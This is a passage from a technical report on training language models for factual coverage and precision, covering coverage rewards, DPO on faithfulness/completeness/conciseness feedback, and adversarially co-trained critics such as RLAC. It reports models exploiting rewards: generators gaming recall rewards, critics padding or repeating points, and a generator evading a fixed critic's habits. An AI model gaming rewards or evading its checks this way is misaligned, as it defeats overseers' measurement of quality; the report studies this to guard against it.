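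Asking models for complete answers may not improve coverage. When Santillana told five models to state every fact the data supported, their average coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana warns that failures in the software that extracts claims can look like low coverage, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. A more promising method is to give the model a list of its contradicted claims and the facts it left out, then ask for a revision. This raised one small model's precision from 0.64 to 0.88.

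Coverage can also go into the training reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, use

$$R = \kappa R_{\text{coverage}} + \gamma R_{\text{precision}} + \mu R_{\text{truth}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{quality}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

where $\kappa$, $\gamma$ and $\mu$ add up to 1. The first two terms use a checklist of facts for each question. Coverage is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly, and precision is the share of the checklist facts it addresses that it gets right. The truth term scores all the answer's claims, including those outside the checklist. A general preference model supplies the quality term to keep the answer readable, and the length term penalises padding.

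Li and colleagues build the checklist by sampling eight answers from the model before training and keeping the important claims that Wikipedia supports. The reward therefore encourages the generator to state facts it already knows, much as FenCE's "unknown" test does. For summaries, a developer would take the checklist from the source document instead.

Rewarding coverage alone causes the opposite fault. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports that generators exploited rewards based on recall, and counters this by requiring every part of an answer to be necessary and correct. Critics can exploit their rewards too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a critic rewarded for including the points in human critiques learned to write far too many points. When the reward also counted precision, the critic eventually learned to repeat one point many times.

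### Feedback on several qualities

Song and colleagues tested what happens when feedback covers one quality or several. Llama-3-70B judged 125,000 summaries of news, reports, meetings and other documents on three measures:

- faithfulness, the share of sentences that the document supports;
- completeness, the share of key facts that the summary includes;
- conciseness, the share of sentences that contain a key fact.

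They paired good summaries with clearly worse ones of the same document and trained Llama-3-8B on the pairs by DPO.

| Basis for preferring a summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Faithfulness | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Completeness | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
| Conciseness | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% |
| Average of the three | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |

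Training on the average of the three scores improved all of them, though faithfulness was about one point lower than with training on faithfulness alone. Human raters confirmed the improvement on 70 documents, where faithfulness rose from 90.2% to 98.0% and completeness from 63.6% to 69.7%. Both scores were higher than those of the untrained Llama-3-70B, which had supplied the feedback.

Training for faithfulness alone hardly reduced completeness, which seems to contradict the warnings that it makes models say less. The result may differ because the training pairs came from existing summaries. The critic never scored what the model wrote during training, so training was less likely to push the model toward ever-shorter summaries that scored well.

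The feedback had to be detailed, but written critiques weren't necessary. A model trained with one overall rating from 1 to 5 averaged 66.2% over the three qualities. Rating each quality separately on the same scale produced the same average, while counting sentences and key facts produced 73.5%. Under the coarse ratings, nearly all the language models' summaries scored 4 or 5, so most of the rejected examples came from older, weaker summarisers. The counts also revealed faults in good models' summaries. Training on about 13,000 pairs gave nearly three quarters of the total gain, and the benefit levelled off after 46,000.

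None of these measures covers the generator's other abilities. Any training that changes its weights can cause the forgetting described earlier for critics, and a penalty that limits drift on summaries may not protect its ability to code or write French. A tuned generator therefore needs the same before-and-after tests as a tuned critic.

### A fixed critic or one that keeps learning

As the generator changes, a fixed critic may stop noticing its errors. *RLAC* (2025) trains the two together as opponents. The generator writes a biography, and the critic names the one fact most likely to be wrong. An outside validator then checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic earns a point and the generator gets none, and if it is right, the reverse. Both update by DPO. In symbols, the generator $g$ and the critic $c$ solve

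$$\max_{g}\,\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R\right]$$

where $R$ is 1 if the named fact is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect critic would always find an error if there was one, so the generator would be rewarded only for biographies with no errors, the strict rule from earlier in this report. A separate check confirms that the fact appears in the biography, because otherwise the critic could earn points by inventing errors.

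The main benefit of *RLAC* is that the validator checks fewer facts. Training raised the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 439,000 checks.

The comparison with a fixed critic used the smaller Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
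| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained alongside | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The generator trained with the fixed critic had slightly higher precision, but it had learned to leave out correct facts along with wrong ones. By the end, about 81% of the facts the fixed critic named as errors were actually correct, against 60% for the learning critic. *RLAC* attributes this to the generator evading the fixed critic's habits. Part of the reason must also be that fewer errors were left to find, since the prompt makes the critic name one every time.

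A developer would have to change this design to check whether a source supports an answer. The critic's prompt instructs it to judge "based on your existing knowledge" and includes no document, so the critic looks for false statements rather than unsupported ones. For summaries, the developer would have to give the critic the source document and have the validator check the claim the critic identifies against that document instead of Wikipedia.

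Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, train the critic to help the generator instead of opposing it. They observed that a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the same generator's revisions hardly improved. They therefore train the critic to write critiques that a particular generator can use. The critic writes four critiques of each answer, and the generator revises the answer with each. A fixed judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads each whole exchange and scores it from 1 to 10. For a high score, the critique must identify a real weakness, the generator must follow the critique, and the answer must improve in that respect. The generator is then trained with DPO to prefer its better revisions to its first drafts. Critic training and generator training alternate for three rounds.

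With Qwen3-8B as both generator and critic, and the critic updated repeatedly, the generator's score on WritingBench, a test of general writing, rose from 72.33 to 76.72. It reached 75.96 with a critic that was trained once and then kept fixed, and 75.41 with gpt-oss-120B as a critic given only a prompt. Most of the gain came from having a critic at all, and repeated updating added 0.76 points. People preferred the version with updating on 36 of 50 prompts and the version without it on 5.

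The content of the critique mattered. Before the generator had any training, revising with the critic's advice raised the score by 2.78 points, compared with 0.97 for revising with no critique and 0.55 for revising with a critique meant for a different answer. In a separate comparison, the gain after training the generator was 3.63 points with a critic trained for that generator and 2.29 with a critic trained for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

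These results come from creative writing and research reports. A critic trained this way could become worse at checking facts, because it gets little reward for a correct critique of an error that the generator can't fix. It may therefore learn to raise only errors that are easy to repair. DCR's separation of detection from critique suggests that developers could avoid this by freezing the model that detects errors and letting only the model that writes the critiques adapt to the generator.

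Two models trained together can both improve by their own standard while users see no benefit. In *RLAC*, the validator guards against this. When random labels replaced its verdicts, precision fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's. In Kim and colleagues' method, the critic and generator both depend on gpt-oss-120B's judgments, so both could learn to write whatever it rates too highly. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 800 of the revisions, and agreed with gpt-oss-120B on the best of four for 89.5% of prompts. The scores are therefore less likely to reflect a quirk of one judge, though two language models may still share a preference that people don't.

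A developer who trains both models should therefore keep some judgements that are not used for training. After each round, people can label a fresh sample of the generator's claims, and a frozen critic from another family can score the same sample. If the training critic's scores keep rising but the human labels do not improve, the developer should stop training. The developer can also track the number of claims, the coverage of key facts and the length of copied passages to see whether the generator is saying less or copying more.
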